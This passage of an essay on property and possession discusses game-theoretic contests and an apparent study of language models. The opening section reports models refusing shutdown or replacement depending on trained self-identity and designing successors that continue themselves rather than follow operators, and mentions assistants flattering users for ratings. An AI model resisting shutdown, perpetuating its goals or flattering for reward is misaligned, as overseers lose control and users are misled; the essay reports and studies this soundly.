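| What the model learned that it was | Says an identical system is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
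| No extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere, and usually refused otherwise. Models that identified with the running process refused in both cases. Models that identified with their goal gave way most readily to an identical system, much as A would give its steel to a B with the same goal.

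These were stated choices in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The scenarios were about weights, processes and training data rather than money or computing time. If the results carry over to resources, a model could count as "mine" either what one conversation is using or what every copy of the model is using, depending on training that included nothing about resources.

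Successors raise a further problem, because the agent may be able to help determine what they want. Suppose A can build a successor that makes four clips per unit of steel. With ten units, the successor will make 20 clips if it uses half the steel for clips and 40 if it uses all of it. So A has a strong reason to influence the successor's goals, even though it doesn't care about its own survival.

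Hao and Ho asked their models to choose how to set up a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, models without extra training chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of cases, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often.

### Resources held for a user

AI systems often control resources on someone else's behalf. Suppose a user buys the ten units of steel and asks A to make clips, then wants the steel back to build a gate. If A's goal is for clips to exist, the user is another B with *s* = 0, and A has a reason to refuse. If its goal is for the user to get what they want, it should return the steel. Either version of A would defend the steel against a thief, so how A responds to the user's request is better evidence of whose steel A takes it to be.

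According to the definition in *Impossibility Results in AI*, if all the information used to calculate an agent's reward comes from another agent, the first agent's locus of self is the second agent. An assistant whose reward information all came from its user would in effect count the user's resources as its own. This depends on the information being accurate, though. An assistant rewarded for its user's ratings might do better by flattering the user than by looking after their resources.

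Hao and Ho report that OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, bars the assistant from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves. That still seems to allow collecting them to complete a user's task. They also point out that the document defines the assistant only as the participant the user interacts with, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant is one running process, the weights or something else.

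### Does agency require a self?

Some writers on AI argue that any agent that can cope with a changing and partly hostile world must maintain a self distinct from its surroundings. Thinking takes time and energy, so the agent has to choose what to think about, and to do that it needs to keep track of what it stands to gain or lose. Even a bacterium maintains such a boundary when it keeps its internal ion concentration steady as conditions outside change. Many animals extend their control beyond the body, to a territory. Rivals make self-maintenance more important, because an agent that fails at it won't last long. If this argument is right, AI systems will come to separate themselves from everything else as they act more independently, whether or not anyone wants them to.

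Ward mentions the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's related view that animals developed a concept of self as a by-product of distinguishing sensations caused by their own movements from those caused by the environment. Ward also cites a 2023 argument by Kulveit and colleagues that language models lacked a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results, but might soon have one.

Other writers reply that some sense of self may be useful to most agents, but that an AI system's needn't resemble a human's. Unlike a person, who has one body, software can run in many places at once and can stop and start again. They suspect that AI systems acquire human-like selves largely because people expect them to. People treat a chatbot as an individual that fears its own end, the model learns to act like one, and records of these conversations become training data for later models. Hao and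 Ho's results fit this reply, since fairly little training on what "I" refers to changed the models' answers about what they would protect.

The argument for a self gives good reason to think that A must track and maintain its own arm and furnace. But A's *goal* still doesn't have to refer to A. If the goal is impersonal, A maintains its furnace because the furnace makes clips, and it should let B melt the furnace down if that would lead to more clips.

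In a hostile world, A has another reason to draw a boundary near itself, because B can lie about its goal, and any agent that wants the steel has a reason to claim that it wants paperclips. Suppose B will spend either all of the steel on clips or none of it, and A can't tell which. If A makes one clip per unit of steel and B makes two, A should hand the steel over only if it is more than 50% confident that B will use it for clips. If B makes only 1.1 clips per unit, A needs to be more than 91% confident. So unless B is much more efficient than A, a little doubt about B's goal is enough reason for A to keep the steel.

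If A knows its own goal better than anyone else's, it may treat strangers much as an agent that wants "clips made by me" would. The difference should appear when A meets a copy it can verify is exact. If A's goal is impersonal, it can trust the copy about as much as it trusts itself, and the two should pool their steel. A should be more careful with a copy that has had further training, since the training may have changed the copy's goal.

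## Why would competitors leave alone what another holds?

Whether robot B should try to take robot A's battery depends on whether A will fight for it, and whether A should fight depends on whether B will back off. So neither can decide what to do from its own goal alone.

Biologists faced this question when they asked why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously in disputes. Konrad Lorenz had argued that animals hold back to avoid endangering their species. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes how John Maynard Smith and George Price replaced this in 1973 with an explanation based on what benefits the individual, for which they introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

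### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe the hawk-dove game, in which two equally matched contestants want the same thing. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove puts on a display but retreats if its opponent fights.

Suppose the battery is worth four deliveries to whichever robot gets it (V = 4), and the loser of a fight loses six deliveries to repairs (C = 6). When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, so each averages −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the battery and neither is damaged, so each averages 2.

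A population of doves isn't stable, because a single hawk among them would earn 4 per contest while they earn 2 from each other. A population of hawks isn't stable either, because a dove among them would earn 0 while they earn −1. To find a stable mixture, let *p* be the share of hawks. A hawk then averages −*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 5*p*, and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. Hawks do better and become more common when their share is below 2/3, and doves do when it is above. The result is the same if every robot fights two thirds of the time. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C when V is less than C.

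In this mixture, each robot averages 2/3 of a delivery per contest. If all the robots were doves, they would average 2. The difference comes from fights, which break out in 4/9 of contests (2/3 × 2/3). In each fight, one of the two robots loses six deliveries.

### Letting possession settle the matter

So far the robots have ignored which of them already has the battery. Maynard Smith and Parker call a difference between contestants an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither their fighting ability nor what the prize is worth to them. They doubt that any real difference is completely uncorrelated. But if such a difference could settle a dispute, we could explain why one side gives way without relying on a small advantage in strength or need.

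A robot that notices who holds the battery can fight when it is the holder and give way when it is the challenger. Maynard Smith later named this the bourgeois strategy. When two bourgeois robots meet, the challenger leaves without a fight and the holder keeps the battery. If each robot is the holder in half of these contests, each averages 2 per contest.

A hawk among bourgeois robots gets 4 as holder, because the challenger gives way, and averages −1 as challenger, because it has to fight. Its overall average is 1.5. A dove gets 2 as holder, because both sides only display, and 0 as challenger, so it averages 1. Bourgeois robots average 2 among themselves, which is more than either, so bourgeois is an ESS against both.

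The bourgeois strategy can also take over from the mixture of hawks and doves. Against that mixture, a bourgeois robot averages 0.67, the same as everyone else. According to Leimar and McNamara, an established strategy that ties with a newcomer in this way resists it only if it does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Here the hawks and doves together average 1.33 against a bourgeois robot, while a bourgeois robot averages 2 against another, so the bourgeois strategy spreads.

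If displays also waste time, bourgeois robots do better with each other than doves do. In a worked example from the College of the Holy Cross, two doves average 15 points each, while two bourgeois players average 25 because they don't need to display to each other.

Following the rule can also remain better than playing hawk when robots are sometimes confused about who the holder is. Suppose that in one contest in ten, both robots think they hold the battery, and they fight. Bourgeois robots would then average 1.7 instead of 2, but a hawk among them would average only 1.25.

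Possession doesn't have to be common either. In *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018), everyone has the same chance of being a holder, but there may be too few holdings to go round. With one battery for every ten robots, a robot would be the holder in about one contest in eleven. A bourgeois robot would average 0.36, and a hawk would average −0.55. These figures hold V and C fixed, but Grafen (1987) points out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that both can depend on the rule the population follows.

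### When the prize is worth a fight

The result changes if the battery's value, V, is greater than the harm from an injury, C. Let V be 8 and C still be 6. Two bourgeois robots now average 4 each. A hawk among them gets 8 as holder and averages 1 as challenger, since it has an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 6. Its overall average is 4.5, so hawks can invade. Once every robot is a hawk, each averages 1, and a lone bourgeois robot would average only 0.5. All the robots would do better if they returned to the bourgeois rule together, but one robot can't restore it by switching alone.

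What decides the matter is the challenger's choice when it expects the holder to fight. Giving way gets it 0 and fighting gets it (V − C)/2, so it should give way only if V is less than C. (This assumes equal fighters. A challenger that is sure to win has no such reason to hold back.)

The rule therefore depends on what animals would do in fights that almost never happen. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, call this an animal's "reserve strategy" and note that the rule is stable only if that strategy would do enough damage.

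This is a problem for an agent that reasons afresh in every dispute. Suppose B attacks and makes clear it won't stop. With V at 4 and C at 6, A would average −1 by fighting and get 0 by letting go, so A should let go. If B can predict this, it has a reason to attack. An animal with an inborn tendency to defend what it holds doesn't have this problem. A reasoning agent could avoid it by committing in advance to fight, or by caring about its reputation in later disputes.

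### The reverse rule works equally well

Suppose instead that every robot follows the anti-bourgeois strategy, giving way when it is the holder and fighting when it is the challenger. When two such robots meet, the challenger takes the battery and the holder leaves. Each is the challenger half the time, so each averages 2, the same as bourgeois robots.

A bourgeois robot would do badly among them. As holder it would fight a challenger that also fights, and average −1. As challenger it would display to a holder that also only displays, and average 2. Overall it would average 0.5. An anti-bourgeois robot among bourgeois robots would also average 0.5, for the same reason. The full set of payoffs, with V at 4 and C at 6, is:

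| Average payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove | against bourgeois | against anti-bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Anti-bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

Each rule is stable once nearly everyone follows it. If a population contains only these two kinds of robot, whichever kind starts out in the majority will take over. Real holders have several advantages that the table leaves out, but robots that fight equally well and value the battery the same have no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

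Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, ruled out a third possibility, in which holders and challengers each fight some of the time. He proved that when two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, an ESS must be a pure strategy, which never chooses an action at random. This holds even if the opponents have incomplete information about each other's role.

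A short proof in the University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* begins by supposing that holders in a stable population sometimes fight and sometimes give way. Both actions must then work equally well, or holders would do better by dropping the worse one. So a newcomer that always fights as holder, and otherwise behaves like everyone else, does just as well as they do. Doing badly against its own kind could still drive it out, but that can't happen here because two holders never face each other, and newcomers who aren't holders behave like everyone else.

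With V at 4 and C at 6, the newcomers would then change everyone else's best strategy. Once holders fight more than two thirds of the time, challengers do better by always giving way, and once challengers always give way, holders do better by always fighting. If challengers had been the first to fight more often, the population would have moved to the reverse rule, anti-bourgeois, instead. Always fighting and always displaying aren't stable at these payoffs, so bourgeois and anti-bourgeois are the only stable strategies.

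### Possession as a traffic light

Drivers at a crossroads can avoid collisions by obeying a traffic light. A driver who expects the cross traffic to keep moving will stop at a red light without enforcement. Economists call this a **correlated equilibrium**, an idea from Robert Aumann. Everyone acts on a signal from a shared source, and nobody can gain by ignoring their own signal as long as the others follow theirs.

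Possession can serve as a signal, as the traffic light does. Both robots can see who has the battery, and under the bourgeois rule the holder fights and the other gives way. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, in contests where the roles don't affect the payoffs, the patterns of behavior an ESS can produce are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat the two players alike and in which anyone who ignored a signal would do worse.

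Possession is only one possible signal. The depot's computer could toss a coin for each dispute, or the robot nearest the north door could always get the battery. If each robot won half the time, either rule would give it the same average of 2. The depot would be just as peaceful, but a robot would treat a battery as its own only until the next dispute over it.

A rational agent therefore has a good reason to want *some* rule that everyone can see and follow. Without one, the robots average 0.67 per contest, and with one they average 2. Once a rule is in place, each robot has a reason to follow it. But before then, the robots can't work out from the payoffs which rule to expect from one another. This supports the convention view of respect, at least for costly disputes between equals. It also partly supports the convergence view, since agents with very different goals would all benefit from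 having a rule.

The economist Robert Sugden makes the same point about two cars approaching each other on a road with no rules. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, summarizes his argument that there are three Nash equilibria, in which both drivers move left, both move right, or each picks a side at random with equal probability. Once a custom exists, it needs little enforcement. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, observes that British drivers often break the laws on seat belts and windscreen wipers, but that even those who are willing to drive drunk usually keep left.

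### Hume's rowers

David Hume gave a similar account of property in the eighteenth century. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away our peace of mind. Others can injure our bodies but gain no use of them by doing so. But our possessions are just as useful to a thief as to us, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone.

Hume's remedy is a convention that leaves everyone in possession of what they have acquired. I see that it is in my interest to leave your goods alone, provided that you leave mine alone, and you see the same. Hume compares us to two men rowing a boat, who pull the oars by an agreement or convention without having promised each other anything. The convention grows slowly, as people repeatedly find that breaking it is inconvenient. Ideas of property and justice come only afterwards, so he thought it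 a fallacy to explain the convention by a right of property.

Hume didn't think people had to become less selfish to leave each other's possessions alone. In his view, benevolence towards strangers is too weak to restrain greed, but greedy people have their own reason to hold back, because they end up with more when possession is secure. He thought "the least reflection" would make this clear.

Hume also described two cases in which people would have no use for "mine" and "thine". One is abundance, since nobody needs to divide up air. The other is affection. Close friends and married couples hold things in common because each cares about the other's good as their own. Two paperclip makers with the same impersonal goal should likewise pool their steel.

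The hawk-dove game adds an upper limit that Hume's two cases don't include. A challenger will fight for a thing that is worth more to it than avoiding injury, even if another holds it. If the thing is worth nothing to the challenger, there is no dispute to settle. So self-interest alone supports respect for possession only for things of intermediate value.

### Two stories about where property came from

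Krier contrasts Hume's account with the one most legal scholars tell, in which people cooperated to create property because they needed it. He traces that story from Hobbes, Locke and Blackstone to the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that property rights develop when their benefits exceed the costs of setting them up. Demsetz's example was a people of the Labrador Peninsula who hunted beaver on common land. When European traders raised the demand for furs in the early 1700s, the hunters began to divide the land into family territories, and families could retaliate against trespassers.

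Krier mainly objects that this story doesn't explain who added up the costs and benefits and chose the new system. The hunters' problem was that they couldn't cooperate in using the land, so it doesn't help to say that they cooperated in replacing the old arrangement. The story also assumes that a beaver belonged to whoever caught it. If hunters had kept sharing their catch, they would have had much less reason to catch too many beavers.

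Conventions avoid both problems, since nobody has to choose the system and the rule about catches can arise in the same way. Krier's main modern example is Sugden's book *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare*, which adapted the hawk-dove game to people. Sugden replaced offspring with utility (how much a person values an outcome) and natural selection with learning and imitation. He expected people to settle on deferring to possessors, partly because possession stands out and is hard to fake. He concluded that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it" (quoted in Crawford 2022). Maynard Smith was more cautious about such uses of game theory. Krier cites his remarks that utility is a somewhat artificial concept and that people may not always behave rationally.

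The two accounts make opposite predictions about what happens when a resource becomes more valuable. Demsetz expected property rights to become clearer, whereas players in the hawk-dove game stop respecting possession once V exceeds C. The beaver hunters seem to support Demsetz, because their boundaries became sharper as fur prices rose. But if families were ready to retaliate, trespassing had also become more dangerous, so C may have risen along with V. Krier adds that Demsetz misread the evidence about trespass. A hungry man could kill beaver for food on another family's land, and did wrong only if he hunted there to sell the meat or furs.

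Krier thinks each story is right about a different period. Following a convention requires so little that early humans could have had one long before they could design institutions. Governing authorities appeared only in the last ten thousand years or so. They could protect possessions that had become worth fighting over, and create complicated rights such as trusts and mortgages, which a simple convention could not produce. Krier calls even the earliest conventions "property rights", but in the terms used here they are control, defence and respect, because no third party enforces them.

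### Things left unguarded

A convention of leaving others' possessions alone is more useful if it also protects things people aren't holding. Krier describes one such convention, taken from Sugden's book, on the Yorkshire coast. People who gathered driftwood there marked their piles with two stones, and other gatherers left them alone. The economist Samuel Bowles similarly suggested that an obviously ploughed and planted field could signal possession even while the farmer was away.

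These examples show how a signal can outlast physical possession, but the hawk-dove payoffs don't explain why anyone would obey it. B can take an unguarded battery without a fight, whatever mark A has put on it.

Something else has to leave B worse off for taking it. A might find out and fight B for it later, or bystanders might side with A. Hume's condition, that I leave your goods alone provided you leave mine alone, could also be enough if A and B will meet many times. Suppose each leaves a battery unguarded every day, and a single theft would end their mutual restraint for good. By stealing, B would gain one battery today but would have to guard or carry its own from then on. The longer B expects to stay at the depot, the stronger its reason to leave A's battery alone.

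### Owners who trade

Hume observes in *Of the transference of property by consent* that stable possession has a drawback. Who holds what depends largely on chance, so people often hold things that suit them badly. They can't just take what suits them better, since nobody's possessions would then be secure. Hume's middle course, as Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, is to let goods change hands when their owner consents.

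Yee shows that trade can spread the same way respect for possession does. In his model, the two contestants value the prize differently. A trader behaves like a bourgeois player, except that a trader who holds the prize sells it if the challenger is also a trader and values it more.

Suppose the battery is worth 6 deliveries to one robot and 2 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the holder. The average value is 4, as before, so bourgeois robots that never trade still average 2. If both robots are traders, a holder that values the battery at 6 keeps it, and the challenger gets nothing. A holder that values it at 2 sells it for a price worth, say, 4. The seller then has 4 instead of 2, and the buyer gains 2 after subtracting the price. Traders average 3 each because the battery always ends up with the robot that values it at 6.

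A single trader does no better or worse than the other robots, because none of them will trade with it. Once traders begin to meet one another, they earn 3 each time, while robots that refuse to trade still earn 2 from everyone, so the traders displace them.

Trade can protect possession even where the bourgeois strategy alone would fail, because a challenger that can buy what it wants has less reason to fight for it. Suppose the loss from an injury is only 3, less than the battery's average value of 4. A hawk among bourgeois robots that never trade would average 2.25, more than their 2, so hawks could invade. But traders average 3 with one another, and a hawk among them would still average only 2.25, because traders fight it whenever they are holders.

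A population of hawks would also be stable at these costs, because the hawks would average 0.5 and a lone trader 0.25. A population could therefore end up either trading or fighting, depending on where it started. Yee suggests that something like this might explain why some kinds of American lawsuit usually settle while others go to trial, though he admits the costs are hard to measure. When fighting costs little and the gains from trade are small, only hawks are stable.

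The model assumes that traders can recognize one another and both sides keep the bargain. A robot that took the payment and then defended the battery as its own would do better than an honest seller, at least until others learned to avoid it. Yee suspects that animals rarely trade with strangers because they have no money and can't keep track of who owes what.

When agents can trade, it is also a disadvantage to value something more because one owns it. A holder that can make two deliveries with a battery, but asks more than six for it because it owns the battery, will never sell to a robot that values it at six. It averages two in a population where others average three. In Yee's model, the successful owner defends its battery from being taken but readily sells it for a high enough price.

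## Why does the holder usually win, and not the challenger?

The successful traders in Yee's model defend what they hold, as bourgeois robots do. But the hawk-dove payoffs equally support the reverse rule, in which the challenger takes the battery and the holder leaves. If only the payoffs mattered, we would expect both rules to be about equally common in nature. Yet *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists only two known species in which challengers regularly attack and holders retreat: a social spider and the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity.

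Holders may have an advantage that the basic game leaves out. Good fighters may tend to end up as holders, or holders may have more to lose. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) describes an argument based on the effort of settling in. An animal new to a territory has to find the best feeding places and establish relations with its neighbors. A challenger must do this wherever it settles, but a holder must do it again only if it loses its place.

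Suppose that fitting a battery takes a robot as long as one delivery, so that a battery is worth four deliveries to the robot that already has it and three to a challenger. The loser of a fight still loses six deliveries. Both rules remain stable, but if some robots follow the bourgeois rule and the rest follow its reverse, the bourgeois rule now takes over from any starting share above 42%, instead of 50%. A small advantage like this makes the bourgeois rule more likely without ruling out the other one. Much of the theory is therefore about whether something else favors holders, even when they are no stronger than challengers and value the prize no more.

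### Challengers with nothing to lose

Grafen argued that the bourgeois rule often isn't stable. He defined what an animal risks by fighting as the offspring it could expect if it retreated, minus those it could expect if it fought and lost. Suppose animals can breed only on a territory, territories last a long time, and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects possession, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it risks almost nothing by fighting. A territory is also especially valuable, because the winner will keep it for a long time.

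Such an animal should fight even when it will probably lose. If it has a 2% chance of ever finding a vacant territory and a 10% chance of beating a holder, fighting is five times as good as waiting, even if every defeat is fatal. Grafen called this the desperado effect. A robot that could do nothing without a battery would be in the same position in a depot with far too few batteries.

The effect appears whenever a rule makes some individuals always lose. Grafen called the differences behind such rules "divisive". Adult size is divisive because the smallest animal would lose every dispute for life. Age is not divisive if the older animal wins, because a young animal that gives way can expect to be old one day. A rule that favored the young would fail, because an old animal will never be young again.

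By this test, the bourgeois rule is divisive where territories are scarce and long-lasting, but the reverse rule is not. Under that rule, an animal that gives up its territory becomes a challenger and can take the next territory it finds. So the desperado effect makes it harder to explain why the reverse rule is so rare.

Grafen himself argued that holders win serious fights because they are better fighters. He added that they may seem to win more often than they do. An animal looking for a territory might visit many to learn which are occupied and how strong the holders are, then make an all-out attack on the weakest holder. An observer would record a long series of retreats and one real fight. Grafen therefore distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners. A challenger that retreats from a strong holder but would have attacked a weak one is showing fear rather than respect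 in the sense used here.

### Letting deaths create vacancies

Kokko and colleagues pointed out that if life without a territory is hopeless, holders as well as challengers have reason to be desperate, because a holder has a great deal to lose. They also objected to treating the number of vacancies as fixed, because it depends on how the animals behave. If many animals without territories die in fights, the survivors have less competition for the next vacancy.

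In their model, each holder produces one offspring per unit of time. The offspring starts life as a "floater", an animal without a territory. When a holder dies of a cause other than fighting, the nearest floater takes its place. Floaters also visit occupied territories, where each side decides whether to fight. If only one is willing, it gets the territory. If both are, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser may die.

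Kokko and colleagues proved that only four outcomes can be stable. In three, holders always fight, while challengers never fight (full respect), sometimes fight (partial respect) or always fight (no respect). In the fourth, the reverse rule, challengers always fight and holders never do.

To see what full respect requires, suppose that half of all defeats are fatal and that nobody currently challenges. If holders die at a rate of 0.7 per unit of time, there are 0.7 vacancies for every animal born, so a floater that waits has a 70% chance of eventually getting a territory. If it fights instead, it has a 50% chance of winning at once. It also has a 25% chance of losing but surviving to wait like the others, which adds 17.5%. Its total chance is 67.5%, so it should wait. If holders die at a rate of only 0.6, waiting gives it a 60% chance and fighting gives it 65%, so it should fight.

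In general, full respect is stable if the holders' death rate is above 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the chance that a defeat is fatal. This condition is demanding because, even if every defeat were fatal, unchallenged holders would have to die so quickly that they left an average of fewer than two offspring.

We can combine the conditions for the three outcomes in which holders fight. Let *m* be the holders' death rate and *f* the floaters' death rate, both leaving out deaths in fights, and let *k* be the number of occupied territories a floater visits per unit of time. Then calculate

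*y* = *f* × [1 − (1 + *d*)*m*] / (*d*²*km*).

If *y* is between 0 and 1, challengers fight in that share of their meetings with holders. If it is 0 or less they never fight, and if it is 1 or more they always do. The table gives three examples in which *f* is 0.5 and *k* is 10:

| Holders' death rate (*m*) | Chance that a defeat is fatal (*d*) | *y* | What challengers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | Always fight |
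| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Fight in 10% of meetings |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.05 | Never fight |

The reverse rule is also stable in all three examples. It is stable whenever (1 + *d*)*m* + *dk*(1 − *m*)/*f* is greater than 1. When full respect is stable, the first term alone is greater than 1, so the reverse rule is stable too. Kokko and colleagues proved the same for partial respect. A holder loses little by retreating if it can live a long time as a floater and soon displace someone else. Adding births and deaths to the model therefore doesn't get rid of the reverse rule.

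If everyone fights at first, many floaters (animals without a territory) die. This shortens the wait for a vacancy, so the surviving floaters have more reason to wait than to fight. It also means that territories are challenged less often, which makes a territory worth more and gives its holder more reason to defend it. Challengers are therefore more likely than holders to stop fighting, so the population is more likely to reach the rule that the holder wins.

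Kokko and colleagues tested this with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, visiting rates and risks of fatal injury, each starting with everyone fighting. The population ended with full or partial respect for ownership in 592 cases, and everyone kept fighting in 398. It reached the reverse rule in only 10 cases, where floaters died very rarely and holders' death rate was on average 44 times as high.

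The contrast between 592 and 10 shows that the reverse rule is hard to reach from universal fighting. This result depends on the starting point, since a population whose holders were timid at first could still end up with the reverse rule. The numbers also don't measure how common respect should be in nature, because the random combinations weren't drawn from real species.

Differences in strength had surprisingly little effect. They increased the animals' tendency to respect possession but weren't needed to produce it. In one example with equally matched animals, challengers fought in about 40% of meetings. When half of all animals were born strong and always beat the weak ones, that share fell to about 23%, because 94% of holders were strong, compared with 48% of floaters.

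So holders can win for a reason other than strength, need or historical accident. But this reason applies only if fights reduce the number of competitors, which won't be true for every kind of agent. If a robot that loses a fight is back from repairs within the hour, the others wait just as long for a battery.

### Takeovers and mistakes

John Maynard Smith had earlier argued that the reverse rule is rare because, if holders always gave way, animals would keep displacing one another and have no time to breed. The model of Kokko and colleagues allows this endless displacement, and the reverse rule still survives. But animals in the model breed continuously, so a displaced holder doesn't lose a half-raised brood. Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Tom Sherratt later included the losses caused by changes of ownership and, according to Fabbri and colleagues, found that even these don't always eliminate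 the reverse rule.

The robot example shows how a wasteful rule can last. Suppose again that a battery is worth 4 deliveries to either robot, and that each robot loses half a delivery in a takeover, one removing the battery and the other fitting it. Each robot then averages 1.5 deliveries per contest under the reverse rule, compared with 2 under the bourgeois rule. But a single bourgeois robot in a population that follows the reverse rule would average only 0.25, because it would keep fighting as holder. A newcomer can do better than the rest only if each robot loses more than two deliveries in a takeover, and even then the successful newcomer is a hawk.

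In that example, it is clear who the holder is. In nature, an owner may return from an absence to find a challenger that believes the place is its own. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that such mistakes make it easier for the bourgeois rule to evolve. In a version of the game with repeated meetings, these mistakes allowed the rule to evolve where it had previously required holders to be better fighters.

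A simple model with the robots suggests that the holder usually wins partly because the bourgeois rule is more stable when both robots sometimes believe they are the holder. In that situation, the bourgeois rule makes both fight, so a hawk, which would also fight, has no advantage. Under the reverse rule, both give way, so a hawk gets the battery without a fight. With V at 4, C at 6 and free takeovers, hawks can invade the reverse rule once this confusion arises in more than one contest in five. The bourgeois rule remains stable until the confusion arises in half of contests, when doves begin to do better.

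In this example, both rules survive if the confusion arises in fewer than one contest in five. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues likewise concluded that confusion doesn't seem to fully explain why the reverse rule is so rare.

### Learning which holders fight back

The challengers in these models know who the holder is, or think they do, but they know nothing else about it. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, studied thieves that can learn how aggressive a particular holder is. These thieves take some of what the holder has, such as food in its territory, without displacing it.

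If thieves treat all holders alike, attacking a thief is worthwhile only when it saves the holder more than it uses up, so it is never worthwhile if the thief takes just as much anyway. But even then, attacking can be worthwhile if thieves can tell which holders are aggressive and rob them less often. Suppose a thief always drains four units of charge from a robot's battery, whether or not the robot attacks, and attacking uses one more unit. If thieves rob a peaceful robot on 80% of their visits and an aggressive one on only 10%, the peaceful robot loses an average of 3.2 units per visit and the aggressive one loses 0.5.

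Caution also benefits thieves, as long as holders differ in how often they attack. So a little variation among holders makes thieves more cautious. This gives holders a reason to be more aggressive, which makes it even more useful for a thief to know whom to avoid.

Hinsch and Komdeur simulated the evolution of territorial defence over 20,000 generations in a population of 1,000 animals, half of them territory holders and half floaters. At the start, no holder defended its territory and thieves ignored the risk of attack. Each floater could visit 20 territories and remembered how often it had been attacked in each. When floaters couldn't use this information, defence evolved only if fighting did very little harm. When they could, the population reached high levels of defence and low levels of theft, even if fighting was harmful and defence did nothing to reduce what a thief took. In some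 cases where fighting was particularly harmful to holders, this process started only after the researchers added tough holders, which made up 10% of the population and suffered a fifth of the usual harm from fighting.

This explains how defence and restraint could develop together from almost nothing. It requires animals to meet repeatedly and remember the results, which Hinsch and Komdeur think is common. But it can't explain why holders win rather than challengers, because an animal in the simulation stays a holder or a floater for life. A thief never takes over the territory, so a rule that the challenger wins can't appear. The thieves' restraint is also closer to fear than to respect, since it depends on how likely the holder is to attack.

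### When challengers see the whole record

Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, found that deterrence worked less well the more challengers knew about a holder. In their game, a challenger can take a holder's resource or leave it alone, and if the challenger takes it, the holder can fight back or yield. Fighting leaves both worse off than yielding does, so a holder with no reputation to protect, such as a robot that reasons afresh in every dispute, should yield.

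Berger and De Silva let individuals play this many times with different partners, sometimes as holder and sometimes as challenger. Before deciding, a challenger can pay a small cost to check the holder's reputation. In one of their examples, the resource is worth 1, a fight costs each side 1.5 on average, and a check costs 0.1. Taking then pays only if the holder fights back less than 40% of the time. (At exactly 40%, the challenger has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1.5, which cancel out.)

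Suppose first that a check reveals only what the holder did the last time someone took from it. A holder that fought back keeps a reputation for toughness for as long as challengers leave it alone, so one fight can bring a long period of peace. A holder that yielded will go on attracting takers. Depending on what challengers do, a holder does best either by always fighting or by always yielding, never by mixing the two.

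In the simulation, 10,000 agents copied whichever strategy had made their friends richest. Checking spread early because holders differed a great deal, and its spread made fighting worthwhile for holders. Once enough holders fought, most challengers stopped checking and left other agents' resources alone. In the example above, about 70% of challengers ended up leaving resources alone without checking, and about 20% still checked first. Only a little taking and fighting remained.

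When a check revealed the holder's last 35 responses, however, nearly everyone ended up taking as challenger and yielding as holder. Challengers could estimate how often each holder fought, and they avoided those that fought at least 40% of the time. Holders had no reason to fight more often than that, so most settled close to 40%. Since holders were now much alike, checking was no longer useful, and challengers began to leave everyone alone without checking. Holders then gained nothing from a record of fighting, so those that always yielded became more common, followed by challengers that always took.

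Deterrence can fail even when challengers see only the last action. In the simulations, it failed when fights did too little harm. Strictly speaking, the model's only ESS is the state in which challengers always take and holders always yield, and populations that start close to it stay there. Berger and De Silva regard this state as the counterpart of the reverse rule. They suggest that it is rare among humans because few starting points lead to it when information is easy to get.

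Some artificial agents may be able to inspect one another far more closely than people can, by reading complete logs or even code. Berger and De Silva modeled human behavior, so applying their result to such agents is an inference. The result suggests that inspection alone wouldn't make the agents' possessions secure. If each holder resists only as much as it must to pass inspection, challengers gain little by inspecting, and once they stop inspecting, holders lose their reason to resist.

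Hinsch and Komdeur's simulation seems to conflict with this, because its thieves also learn how often a holder attacks, yet defence flourishes. This may be because those thieves respond gradually, so a holder that becomes slightly more aggressive always suffers slightly less theft. Berger and De Silva's challengers instead use a cutoff, and a holder gains nothing from aggression beyond it. An agent that calculates its best response precisely would also use a cutoff, so deterrence might be more fragile among capable reasoners than among animals that learn by trial and error.

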